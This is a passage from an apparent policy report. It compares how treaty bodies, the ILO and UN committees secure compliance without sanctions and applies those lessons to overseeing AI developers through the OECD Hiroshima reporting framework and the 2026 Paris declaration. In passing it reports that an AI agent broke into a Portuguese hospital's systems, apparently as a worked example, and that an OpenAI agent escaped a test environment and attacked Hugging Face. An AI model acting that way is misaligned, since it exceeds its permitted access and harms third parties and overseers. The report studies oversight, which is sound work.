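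In their view, the important feature of a treaty is its "depth", meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. They illustrate this with two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and agree to lower it. If one cheats, the other raises its own tariff again for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the general rule is that the punishment must harm a state at least as much as cheating benefits it.

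The two sides read the ozone treaties differently. Chayes and Chayes note that a 1985 convention required little more than cooperation on research, yet by 1990 governments had agreed to phase out CFCs completely. They see this as a reason to begin with modest duties and tighten them later. Downs and colleagues answer that most emissions cuts came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, and cite research suggesting that polluters were ready to make them voluntarily. They accept that new technology, prices or ideas can make a strict treaty easy to comply with, but a supervisory body cannot count on such changes.

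Both sides also cite the rules on oil tankers. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but nobody could easily check what a captain did far from land. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so that it would not mix with oil. Almost every owner complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

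The tanks probably worked because inspectors could see whether a ship had them and ports could detain ships that didn't, so the international organisation overseeing the rules didn't need to detain any itself. An AI body might similarly specify evidence that is easy to check and leave governments to decide whether a developer without it may sell in their markets.

### Courts, voters and allies abroad

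*Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2009) argues that governments have little reason to enforce human rights treaties against each other. A country can answer a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, but it would gain nothing by mistreating its own prisoners because another country mistreats its prisoners. A government that tortures detainees may still keep its trade agreements, so its trading partners may not care about its reputation for torture.

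Simmons therefore looks for the effects of treaties inside the country. A treaty can put a reform on the agenda of a government that did not oppose it but was busy with other things. People can also invoke the treaty in court. The Israeli Supreme Court, for example, ruled that certain interrogation methods broke Israel's obligations under the torture convention. Parliament could override the ruling only by passing a law that expressly allowed the methods, which would have been hard to defend in public.

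The third route is campaigning. Simmons reasons that people organise when they value a right and think they have a chance of winning it, and that a treaty can increase both. The effect should be small in a harsh dictatorship, where protest is hopeless, and in a stable democracy that already protects the right. It should be largest in the many countries between the two.

Her theory is about ratified treaties more than findings, but judges who interpret a treaty may consult the reports of the committee that oversees it. Campaigners can also cite a finding as an independent statement that their government has broken its word.

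Protest can also make repression more likely. Conrad and Ritter (2014) argue that popular mobilisation threatens leaders and so gives them more reason to repress, while effective courts give them less. If they are right, a finding that encourages protest could put people at risk in a country whose judges cannot protect them.

Keck and Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* studies international networks of activists, from the campaigns against slavery to those for human rights in Latin America. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises their best-known idea, the "boomerang": local activists whose government blocks them turn to international groups, which persuade foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on that government. Toonen's petition to Geneva and O. F. Nelson's for the Samoans followed much the same pattern, though only Toonen's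 succeeded.

International groups can also ask local activists for help. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes groups that meet an obstacle in international policy and then start a campaign that draws in local activists. A supervisory body that receives a petition from such a campaign might want to know whether the people named in the petition chose its aims.

The explanations differ most clearly in whom they expect to change. Suppose a committee finds that the police in several countries beat detainees, and asks each government to put cameras in its cells:

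- Chayes and Chayes would expect money and training to help most, because many of the governments would be willing but unable to comply.
- Downs and colleagues would expect governments that rely on beatings for confessions to refuse or cheat, however much help they get.
- Simmons would expect progress where lawyers can take the matter to an independent court or people have some room to protest.
- Keck and Sikkink would allow for progress even without such courts, if local campaigners have allies abroad whom the government cannot easily ignore.

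All four explanations could be right about different countries, or even about the same one. Toonen's petition had so much in its favour that its success cannot show which matters most.

### A simple model: comply, breach or leave

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how these explanations fit together. A party under supervision can comply, stay and break the rule, or leave. It loses *c* if it complies and *x* if it leaves. If it stays and breaks the rule, the body publicly finds the breach with probability *p*, and the party then loses *r* in votes, lawsuits, customers or goodwill. A party that simply minimizes its expected loss complies only if *c* is less than both *p* × *r* and *x*.

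The numbers below are invented and have no particular unit.

| Case | Comply (*c*) | Breach (*p* × *r*) | Leave (*x*) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example one | 4 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 5 | Comply |
| Example two | 7 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 5 | Leave |
| Example two, with criticism twice as damaging | 7 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 5 | Leave |
| Example two, with breaches half as likely to come to light | 7 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 5 | Breach |

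In example two, the party would rather comply than face a finding, but it would rather leave than do either. Doubling the damage from criticism makes no difference, because the party avoids that damage by leaving. Stronger criticism cannot make a party comply if it would lose more by complying than by leaving.

The last row shows that better detection can make a party leave instead of reform. A party that expects to get away with a breach will stay and file misleading reports. If the body improves its detection from 0.4 to 0.8, the party leaves, and the body loses whatever it was learning from the reports. This is not a reason to avoid close inspection, but a full list of members may be a sign that inspection is weak.

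Each theory concerns a different part of the model. Depth, as Downs and colleagues use the term, is roughly *c*, and the help that Chayes and Chayes recommend would lower it. Voters, courts and foreign allies mostly affect *r*. The value of *p* depends on how a body gets its information. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai contrasts the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which inspectors make routine and special visits, with most human rights treaties.

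To keep the party in example two, the body would have to bring the cost of complying below 5 or find someone to raise the cost of leaving. If leaving cost 9, the party would comply. One way to raise that cost is to keep examining parties after they leave. For example, a company cannot escape the OECD's contact points by resigning, because it never had to join.

The model does not include persuasion, although a government may come to think that a rule is right and stop weighing the burden of following it. It also leaves out learning, such as the discovery that tanks are easier to check than discharges at sea.

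The model also treats each party as a single decision-maker. Repealing the sex law was unwelcome to Tasmania's government but not to Australia's federal government, so no single value of *c* describes Australia. The model also assumes that every breach is a choice, but the countries that could not count their CFCs had made a mistake or lacked the means to do better. For these reasons, a finding may sometimes work where the model predicts failure. The model is most useful when compliance is burdensome and any breach is deliberate.

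### What could apply to an AI developer

A frontier developer has money and skilled engineers, so a lack of capacity would rarely excuse a missing report, but unclear rules might. A developer and a supervisory body could disagree in good faith about which incidents are serious enough to report. An exchange of questions could settle the disagreement and also reveal the standards a developer uses to judge itself. Chayes and Chayes describe a Pentagon legal unit that checked missile-defence tests against the treaty with the Soviet Union. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had ever seen them.

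One weakness of jawboning is that a company can keep assessing a request without ever openly refusing it, as Meta did over the word "transgenderism". An oversight body would need to set deadlines after which it treats silence as a refusal.

Capacity matters more for the home state. Chayes and Chayes note that when a treaty's real target is private conduct, a government has to pass laws, write regulations and build an agency to enforce them. Even capable governments may fail at this. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany, although both countries controlled such exports. So even if the United States promised to supervise its AI developers, it might not know what they were doing.

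The argument about enforcement applies most directly to companies, since a developer that delays a release for safety tests may lose sales to a rival. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* models regulation in which firms give up the short-term gains of evasion only if they care enough about future dealings with the enforcer. A body without sanctions gives them little reason to care unless a regulator may act on the body's findings. Governments can also encourage honesty. Potoski and Prakash (2004), in *The Regulation Dilemma*, report that governments have offered incentives to businesses that police themselves and promptly report and correct violations of environmental rules.

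Simmons's theory needs more adapting, because a company has no voters. Its staff are perhaps the nearest equivalent. They may care about safety, can often tell whether a finding is accurate, and are costly to replace if they resign. But staff who own shares lose money if a release is late.

Customers put less pressure on a developer when the harm falls on someone else. The Portuguese hospital whose computers an AI agent broke into may not be one of the developer's customers, and those customers may be happy with the product. Investors will probably care most if they expect a finding to lead to lawsuits or new rules. Li and Wu's results for listed companies in the Global Compact already give reason to doubt that shareholders will apply pressure.

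The boomerang could also work against a company. Myanmar groups tried it against Telenor with help from a Dutch organisation. The Portuguese hospital could take a finding about a Californian developer to the European Commission, which can impose fines. The developer could leave the supervisory body, but it would still face the Commission as long as it sold its models in Europe.

The home government has the most direct influence over what a developer loses by leaving. It could require its developers to take part, or buy only from those that do. But a government that opposed the body might reward a developer for leaving, which would make *x* negative in the model. The developer would then leave even if it lost nothing by complying.

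## What the studies of states show

A single case such as Toonen's cannot show whether supervision without sanctions usually works, so political scientists compare many states over many years. Their results have become more favourable to supervisory bodies since the early 2000s, partly because researchers now measure abuse differently.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Governments that join treaties are often already willing to comply, a problem known as self-selection. A government that has decided to stop its police from beating suspects has little to fear from the Committee against Torture, so it may ratify the convention, report on time and welcome questions. If beatings then become rarer, the Committee will seem to have caused a change that was already under way.

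Researchers can correct for observable differences between states. Suppose a committee has reviewed eight of ten rich democracies and two of ten poor dictatorships. Every democracy scores 1 for its treatment of prisoners, every dictatorship scores 0, and the reviews have no effect. The reviewed states still average 0.8 and the others 0.2. To remove this false effect, researchers give more weight to the unusual cases. Each of the two unreviewed democracies counts five times, and each of the eight reviewed ones counts 1.25 times. After the same adjustment for the dictatorships, both averages are 0.5.

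This method fails if the eight reviewed democracies also had more conscientious ministers, which no dataset records. Some researchers instead match each state that joins with similar states that have not. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* analyses ratifying the torture convention and using torture together, since a government may decide on both at once. No statistical method can rule out that an unmeasured willingness to comply explains a result, but researchers can calculate how strong that willingness would have to be to overturn it.

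Studies of criticism tend to err in the other direction. Supervisory bodies mostly criticise governments that behave badly, so simply comparing states would suggest that criticism causes abuse. Comparing each state with its own past removes the lasting differences between states such as Sweden and Belarus. But criticism often follows an unusually bad year. If a government normally arrests about 100 trade unionists a year and then arrests 200, the next year's figure will probably be lower whether or not anyone criticises it.

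Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random which members of the public read a piece of criticism, but they cannot randomise which governments a UN committee criticises.

Better monitoring can also make conduct look worse. Suppose guards beat 100 prisoners a year and outsiders hear about 20 of them. The government then lets inspectors in, and the next year the guards beat 80 prisoners and outsiders hear about 60. Beatings have fallen by a fifth, but recorded beatings have tripled. Similarly, if an AI body persuaded developers to report more of their incidents, the increase in reports might look like a sudden rise in incidents.

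The political scientist Christopher Fariss developed human rights scores that try to correct for this. Older scores relied mostly on yearly reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, both of which have come to look harder for abuse and to count more kinds of it. Fariss's method adjusts for this stricter standard by using records of events such as mass killings as a fixed point of comparison. This depends on the assumption that researchers have counted these events consistently, and the correction will be wrong if they haven't.

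The choice of scores matters for the best-known sceptical study, Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002). Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. She found that countries that had ratified a treaty often behaved no better than she would otherwise have expected, and sometimes worse, though full democracies did better. She suggested that ratifying lets a government express support for the treaty's values, which can reduce the pressure on the government to change.

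Fariss reached a different result in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2018), finding that ratification was associated with better practice after he adjusted for stricter monitoring. Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from how they measure abuse. Neither study settles whether reporting works, because a state can ratify a treaty and never send a report.

### Reviews by the Committee against Torture

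Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, tested the effect of the reporting duty itself, following 154 parties to the torture convention from 1988 to 2014. Since all had ratified the convention, the study compares states with different records of reporting and review, not members with non-members.

They used Fariss's scores, which cover killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention as well as torture. A score of 0 is the average across all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation, a common measure of how spread out scores are.

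Average scores rose among states with three or more reviews, states with one or two, and states that had never reported. The states that never reported started with better scores, but the others overtook them. This counts against the idea that only well-behaved governments report. However, a state that reports every four years needs most of a decade to complete three reviews, so the groups also differ in how long their states had belonged to the convention.

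Creamer and Simmons then weighted the states as described above. They took account of each state's wealth, population, level of democracy, openness with economic data, earlier human rights score, record of joining treaties, and how many of its neighbours reported. They measured the result two years after each review.

Being reviewed in a particular year had an estimated effect of 0.15 on a state's score, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The number of past reviews mattered more, with each additional one raising the score by about 0.235. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was removing authoritarian officers from the leadership of the army and police. Ukraine's rose by 0.185 after the Orange Revolution.

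Creamer and Simmons call this improvement modest, but it seems large for one more appearance before a committee. Some of it may come from a willingness to reform that their data did not capture. They calculated that the result would no longer be statistically significant by the usual test if the reviewed states had a hidden advantage of 0.1, less than half the estimated effect.

That possibility is worth taking seriously because *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), an earlier article by the same pair, found that a government's commitment to human rights and its administrative capacity strongly influenced whether it reported at all. The 2019 study adjusts for signs of commitment, such as accepting petitions, but a government can accept petitions without caring much about them.

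In their 2019 study, Creamer and Simmons also look for evidence of how reviews might work. They argue that even an evasive report can help, because it gives other people a reason to contradict it. Between 2007 and 2014, the Committee typically received more than five alternative accounts for each government report. In all but two of those years, domestic groups sent more of them than international organisations did.

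Governments with worse records generally attracted more alternative reports. But local groups were much more reluctant to write them where the government tortured systematically, so the process probably works least well in the countries where prisoners need it most.

Creamer and Simmons also searched leading newspapers in fifteen Latin American countries. Coverage of the review rose sharply in the year it took place, and the papers kept reporting the Committee's recommendations the year after. They found more than thirty articles in each of Mexico and Venezuela in the year of the review. They found far fewer in Brazil, Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia, largely because the Committee had reviewed those states less often.

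Chile's parliament provides the clearest link between a recommendation and a law. In 2009 the Committee told Chile to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention. President Michelle Bachelet proposed a bill that September and said she intended to comply, but the bill never passed the lower house. Ten left-wing deputies introduced a new bill in 2014, also citing the Committee, and it became law in November 2016. By then, senators had removed an article that would have ruled out amnesties, pardons and time limits for torture.

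Argentina took longer. In 2004 the Committee recommended a national body that could inspect prisons and investigate torture. Parliament made little progress until members of a UN subcommittee visited in 2012. One senator then urged his colleagues to act quickly because the UN representatives would be coming back.

These cases show that politicians used the Committee's recommendations, at least when they already wanted something similar. The cases are weaker evidence about other regions, because Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America for its active campaign groups, fairly free press and history of relatively democratic institutions. The two researchers do not expect the same results in stable dictatorships.

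In a companion article, Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, document four ways in which reporting can help across several treaties. Officials may absorb the treaty's values, ministries may learn how to carry it out, people may organise around a review, and the law may develop. The article is about how reporting could improve conduct and does not estimate how much it does. (Its first three charts were wrong when it first appeared, and the journal corrected them online in 2020.)

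*The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (2018), by the same pair, had also linked reviews to better practice under the women's rights convention. Similar results for two treaties are less likely to be due to chance, but a study by a different team using different assumptions would be a better check.

### Labour reports and labour complaints

Studies of the ILO partly provide that check, but they disagree. *The effect of ILO conventions on Labor standards* (Samwer, 2018) summarises earlier research as suggesting that high ratification rates had not improved the protection of workers.

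Faradj Koliev, Thomas Sommerer and Jonas Tallberg reached a more positive conclusion in 2021. They found that when ILO reports exposed treaty violations, severe restrictions on labour rights declined. Governments responded fairly quickly, and repeated reporting could bring further improvement.

In *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*, a working paper not yet peer reviewed, Ma (2025) asks whether governments' own reports or complaints from outsiders have more effect. The paper covers 177 states from 1985 to 2012 and uses an index of 37 possible violations of union rights, 21 in law and 16 in practice. The index gives serious violations more weight. A general ban on unions counts for 10 points, for example, while requiring workers to get authorisation to join one counts for 1.

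To study reporting, Ma looked at the 23 states that completed ratification of the two main conventions on union rights during the period, and so had to report on both. Ma compared each with similar states that had not ratified both. The law improved for about three years after ratification, by roughly the difference between American and Vietnamese labour law in 2000, but practice did not improve.

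Ma studied complaints using more than 1,000 cases before the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association, which had produced more than 3,000 reports. Each new report was associated with an improvement in practice of 0.11 to 0.13 points a year later, whichever years and other factors Ma included. The estimates for the law were less stable, ranging from 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.15.

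These are small numbers on a scale where a ban on unions counts for 10 points. The average state faced about six complaints over the 28 years, each lasting two to three years. Ma calculates that these complaints together had about the same effect as abolishing one authorisation rule and stopping employers from hiring only people who stay out of unions.

Ma attributes this to governments and unions knowing different things. A labour ministry can describe the labour code, while a union organiser who was sacked can tell the committee what happened, and the committee can then ask for that worker's reinstatement. Ma sees a similar pattern elsewhere. Studies tend to find changes to policies and institutions when an organisation mainly does its own assessments, as the World Bank did in its *Doing Business* reports, and they often find changes in behaviour when outsiders can contribute.

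Ma estimated the effects of reporting and complaints with different methods, so the two results are not directly comparable. The procedures also differ less than the argument requires, because unions can comment on governments' reports. Ma replies that governments can choose which unions to consult and may skip the consultation.

Complaints may also follow unusually bad years, after which some improvement was likely anyway. The index draws partly on the ILO's own reports. When Ma left out violations that only the ILO had recorded, the effect on practice shrank slightly and was statistically significant only by a looser standard.

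Koliev and his colleagues found that ILO reporting helped, but Ma found that it changed only the law, not practice. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Koliev and his colleagues examined reports that exposed violations, and they did not separate law from practice. Ma compared states that had a duty to report with states that did not, regardless of what the ILO then said about them. Both could be right if a reporting duty mostly improves laws, while public criticism of a serious violation achieves more.

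In Cambodia, the ILO supplied information, and another government, the United States, added an incentive that the ILO lacks. Cambodia had shown little interest in the conventions on union rights until it negotiated a textile agreement with the United States, under which it could export more clothing if it substantially complied with labour standards. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1999, and Cambodia ratified both conventions a few months later.

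An AI oversight body could therefore gain a good deal from hearing the people affected by a developer's products. In the earlier example, only the Portuguese hospital could describe what happened to its computers, even if the developer's report described its safety policy accurately. The evidence that hearing from those affected would change developers' conduct more than reports alone comes largely from Ma's paper.

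### How often states carry out findings on petitions

The largest body of evidence on petitions is the dataset in *A Room Full of 'Views'* (Ullmann and von Staden, 2024). It covers every published decision on individual complaints by the UN human rights treaty bodies from 1979 to 2019, and what is known about compliance. More than 1,400 of these decisions found a violation.

States complied with 19 to 39 per cent of these findings, according to *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions*, an OpenGlobalRights article by one of the dataset's creators. The figure depends partly on how one counts compliance. If a government releases a prisoner but refuses to compensate him, its response is a failure under a strict count but partial compliance under a graded one.

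For comparison, the article cites studies that found compliance of 50 to 60 per cent with human rights judgments in the European system and 14 per cent with those of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Judgments in both systems are binding, so binding force alone does not guarantee a better result. But the courts deal with different states and order different remedies. The Inter-American Court often orders several in one case, sometimes including prosecutions, which makes full compliance harder.

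Compensation was the remedy states were least likely to provide after a treaty body's finding, but it is the one they provide most readily after a regional court's judgment. OpenGlobalRights suggests this may be because most UN committees rarely say how much a state should pay. A justice ministry told to pay "adequate compensation" has to choose a figure, defend it to the finance ministry and perhaps argue about it with the victim. None of this is necessary if a court orders it to pay €20,000.

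This fits Chayes and Chayes's argument that unclear rules cause many breaches. But governments may also pay a regional court's award because the judgment binds them, so naming a sum might not be enough to close the gap. Ullmann and von Staden find more generally that the features of a decision strongly affect whether a state carries it out. An AI body could at least write findings that leave little room for argument, such as a request to notify every affected hospital within 30 days.

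States with capable and independent civil services provided remedies to victims more often and more quickly. They were substantially more likely still to comply if they also had free civil society groups that could pressure the government. Wealth and region seem to matter less than one might expect. The states with the best records included Switzerland and Finland, but also Uruguay, Panama, Sierra Leone and Namibia.

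Compliance fell in the early 2000s, when the committees began to issue many more findings. It recovered in the early 2010s and then stayed at about 40 per cent. OpenGlobalRights takes this as a sign that states were not turning away from the system. But the data stop in 2019, before the UN's cash crisis led committees to cancel sessions, so the trend may have changed since then.

A compliance rate also doesn't measure the effect of a finding. Some governments may have been about to free the prisoner or change the law anyway, as Downs and his colleagues would point out. In other cases, a finding may have helped a government that already wanted to act, as it did in Australia after Toonen's petition. The rate may also miss reforms that a government makes for later victims without compensating the person who complained.

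These findings also have a self-selection problem, because they cover only states that have accepted the petition procedure. Governments that expect to lose cases and dislike the remedies have good reason to stay out, so a compliance rate of 40 per cent among participating states does not mean that the United States or China would comply at the same rate.

The researchers also had to rely on what governments and petitioners told the committees. If a government wrote that it had sent a finding to the relevant authorities and the petitioner had stopped pursuing the case, the researchers probably had little other evidence. An AI oversight body could make later studies much easier by asking both sides the same few questions after a fixed time, such as whether the developer had changed the system and who had checked the change.

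### When criticism helps and when it backfires

Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) is the classic study of shaming, the public criticism of named governments. It covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and counts criticism from the UN's human rights commission, Amnesty International and the news media. Governments often improved political rights after criticism, for instance by holding elections. But they rarely reduced killings, torture or political imprisonment, which sometimes got worse.

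Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. Some governments could change an election law but not control soldiers or police in distant provinces. Others used violence to offset reforms they had made under pressure. For example, a president might allow an opposition party to run but have its organisers beaten so that it would not win.

Hafner-Burton's results for violence look worse than those of Creamer and Simmons, which several differences between the studies could explain. Hafner-Burton studied public criticism from many sources in an earlier period, while Creamer and Simmons studied repeated meetings between a government and one committee. Creamer and Simmons also used Fariss's scores, which did not exist when Hafner-Burton published in 2008. If criticism led monitors to look harder at a country, the older scores could show an increase in torture when only the reporting had increased.

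Hafner-Burton's results are harder to reconcile with the finding by Koliev and his colleagues that ILO reports worked especially well against severe violations. But a severe violation of labour rights may be a law that bans unions, which a parliament can repeal, while a government that kills its opponents may believe that its survival depends on doing so. In the terms of the earlier model, the government that kills its opponents has much more to lose by complying than the one that bans unions.

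Who makes the criticism also matters. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied recommendations in the Universal Periodic Review in *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018). They found that governments were gentler with their strategic partners, but that states were more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than the same one from a less friendly state. Criticism such as France's call for the United States to close Guantánamo should therefore have the best chance of acceptance.

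But acceptance is a limited measure. The United States could accept a recommendation to close the camp and still keep it open. A government may also accept a friendly state's recommendation out of courtesy, or because the two governments agreed on the wording beforehand.

In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman argues that governments often criticise rivals to damage them, and that leaders who receive such criticism can gain support at home by defying it. The members of any body run by governments may therefore be most willing to criticise the states that are least likely to listen to them.

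Survey experiments can examine more closely whether ordinary people react this way. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz tested how foreign criticism affects Americans' support for complying with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which also relies on social pressure instead of penalties. Criticism by foreign countries increased that support.

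Criticism had the strongest effect when the country had done part of what it had promised. It had less effect when the country had done nothing or had fully complied, and a government that had partly complied could reduce the effect by defending itself. Democrats responded more than Republicans. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

That last result doesn't necessarily contradict Terman and Voeten's, because Tingley and Tomz surveyed public opinion, while Terman and Voeten looked at diplomats' formal replies. Unlike survey respondents, diplomats have to consider the next trade negotiation with an ally.

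In *Citizens and Condemnation* (2019), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones examined how the Chinese authorities and public responded to foreign pressure over human rights, and found evidence of backlash. When people saw the pressure as an attack by a rival such as the United States, it could make them think better of their own country's human rights record. State media have an incentive to publicise such criticism.

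The American and Chinese results need not contradict each other. Climate policy is an ordinary subject of party politics in the United States, and someone who already favours stricter rules may welcome a foreign government's support. In China, the state has much more control over how people learn of foreign criticism and can present it as an insult to the nation. The experiments also record people's opinions soon after they read a message, and those opinions may not last or affect what their government does.

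The Chinese evidence suggests that, for an AI body, who announces a finding could matter as much as how it is worded. If an American official announced a finding against a Chinese developer, Chinese newspapers could easily present it as an American attack. That might be harder if the finding came from a panel that included Chinese experts and had recently criticised an American company too. This is a guess, because no experiment described here tested such a panel.

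### Where the evidence is strongest

The best-supported condition for reporting and petitions to work without sanctions is that people outside the government can supply information and press for change. Creamer and Simmons found groups outside the government active around reviews, and governments complied more with petition findings where civil society was free. Ma's results for labour complaints also support this, but they still need independent confirmation. The main doubt is that governments that tolerate campaigners may be more willing to reform for other reasons.

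The other conditions have less behind them, and several depend on a single study or dataset:

| Condition | Strength of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The state has democratic institutions or a capable, independent civil service | Fairly strong: Hathaway on democracies and OpenGlobalRights on civil services | Such states may be more willing to comply anyway |
| A committee reviews the same state repeatedly | Moderate: results for torture and women's rights | Both results come from Creamer and Simmons |
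| Public reports expose severe labour violations | Moderate: Koliev and colleagues | One team, and no separation of law from practice |
| Outsiders can bring complaints, so that practice changes as well as law | One working paper, by Ma | Different methods for reports and complaints |
| The finding asks for something precise | One dataset, by Ullmann and von Staden | The argument about compensation rests on a comparison with binding courts |
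| The criticism comes from a friendly government | One study of diplomatic replies, by Terman and Voeten | Tingley and Tomz found no significant advantage for allies in public opinion |
| Backlash follows criticism from a rival | Evidence from China, by Gruffydd-Jones | The American experiments found that foreign criticism increased support for compliance |

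## What AI developers report today and how well they keep their word

AI developers began reporting on themselves to an international organisation only in 2025, so researchers can't yet track them over decades, as they have tracked the states that joined the torture convention. The record so far consists of voluntary promises and a few attempts to score how well companies kept them. The closest equivalent to a state's reporting duty is a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7.

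### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline that the Center for AI and Digital Policy maintains, summarises the code's eleven voluntary actions. A developer should:

- identify and reduce risks while it builds a system
- watch for weaknesses after release
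- report publicly on its systems
- share information with others
- adopt policies for governance and risk management
- invest in security
- help people recognise AI-generated content
- research safety
- apply AI to global problems
- support technical standards
- safeguard the data it puts into its systems

This list is so broad that a company could write several pages about AI and climate change and very little about whether its agents can break out of a test environment.

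In March 2024 the G7's ministers asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies apply the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, and the final version opened on 7 February 2025. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions follow the eleven actions and cover topics including risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Companies fill in an online form, and the OECD publishes the result on its website. They can report at any time, and the OECD invites them to update their reports every year.

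The OECD describes no step at which anyone checks a company's answers, sends it further questions or judges its conduct. A government that reports to the Human Rights Committee has to face experts who have read other people's accounts of its prisons, but an AI developer faces no comparable review. Its report is its own statement, which the OECD publishes on its website without endorsing. The OECD analyses the reports as a group but makes no findings about individual companies.

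Outsiders cannot reply to the reports either. Suppose the Californian developer wrote that it monitors its agents at all times. The Portuguese hospital whose computers one of those agents entered could not attach a comment to the report, but it could quote that claim in a complaint to one of the OECD's National Contact Points. The OECD could make this easier by telling contact points to check an AI developer's Hiroshima report whenever they receive a complaint about it.

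The answers are also hard to compare because each company uses its own categories. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both published their first Hiroshima reports on 22 April 2025. The safety policies they had in force that month would support quite different answers to the basic question of how a developer classifies its models' risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also covered nuclear and radiological weapons and AI that does AI research, but it did not yet have a formal threshold for cyberattacks, so only OpenAI could judge by its own standard whether its best model had become dangerously good at hacking.

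In December 2025 the G7's ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier for users to understand, as CAIDP notes. Common definitions would help users more than a better layout.

### Who has filled it in

Seventeen organisations published the first reports on 22 April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or Elon Musk's xAI. Seven were large Japanese companies or AI firms, such as NEC and SoftBank, probably because Japan had started the process and promoted it at home. By 4 May 2026 the total had reached only 25, although 66 countries and regions had joined a group supporting the process. The OECD analysed the first round in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025).

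On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0. The new questionnaire is simpler, covers AI agents, and separates companies that build models from those that build applications or only use them. The OECD said it wanted to reach beyond large developers, particularly to small and medium-sized businesses. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the questionnaire.

The OECD (2026) list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral AI and the Canadian developer Cohere, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and Google reported in the first round and may simply not have pledged in advance to report again. No major Chinese developer is on this list or among the first seventeen reporters, which is unsurprising because the G7 created the scheme.

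The list also includes Fayston Preparatory School and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Their reports may be useful to other schools and transport operators, but counting them makes the total a poor measure of how well the framework covers frontier AI. A supervisory body would learn more from one report by Meta than from ten more by companies that use chatbots.

The OECD's next analysis will use reports that arrived by 1 September 2026. Companies that missed this date can still report. The framework sets no penalty for companies that pledged and then sent nothing.

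CAIDP belongs to the process's group of supporting organisations, yet it told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give people the legal clarity they need to protect their rights. It welcomed the first company reports but asked governments to turn the principles into enforceable law. Its criticism is fair, but a law would also need definitions and categories, and the questionnaire is an easy way to find out which ones companies can use.

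### What companies promised in Paris

French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, in Paris and by video. The resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, contains promises by both governments and companies.

In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), frontier developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". The declaration does not specify when, in what detail, or to whom. Developers also promise to support testing by independent evaluators, but only where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing practices. A company that already allows a little outside testing could reasonably claim that it does not need to change anything.

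The promise on shutdowns is firmer. Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop a model within their control, including during training and internal use. This promise concerns what a company does, not just what it publishes, and it covers models the public has never seen. That coverage matters because an OpenAI agent broke out of a testing environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

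All signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, readers could compare companies more easily than they can with the Hiroshima reports. But the declaration doesn't define "non-sensitive", so a developer could withhold its most important results.

The text is weakest on incidents. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, but they do not promise to report any particular incident. They also see value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help and what it might cover. So even the governments and companies that were willing to sign have not settled whether any international body should receive incident reports. Governments committed more clearly to giving whistleblowers secure and confidential channels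 for raising concerns about systemic risks. Such channels could do for AI what union comments do for the ILO, if the information reached someone who could use it.

The signatories did not all publish the same text. The Dutch version and the French version, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list verification among the areas where results are urgently needed. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out the word. The difference has little practical effect, since no version specifies who would verify anything.

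The Canadian page lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories on 9 November. The Dutch page of 10 November lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to new signatures, so any count of signatories should include its date.

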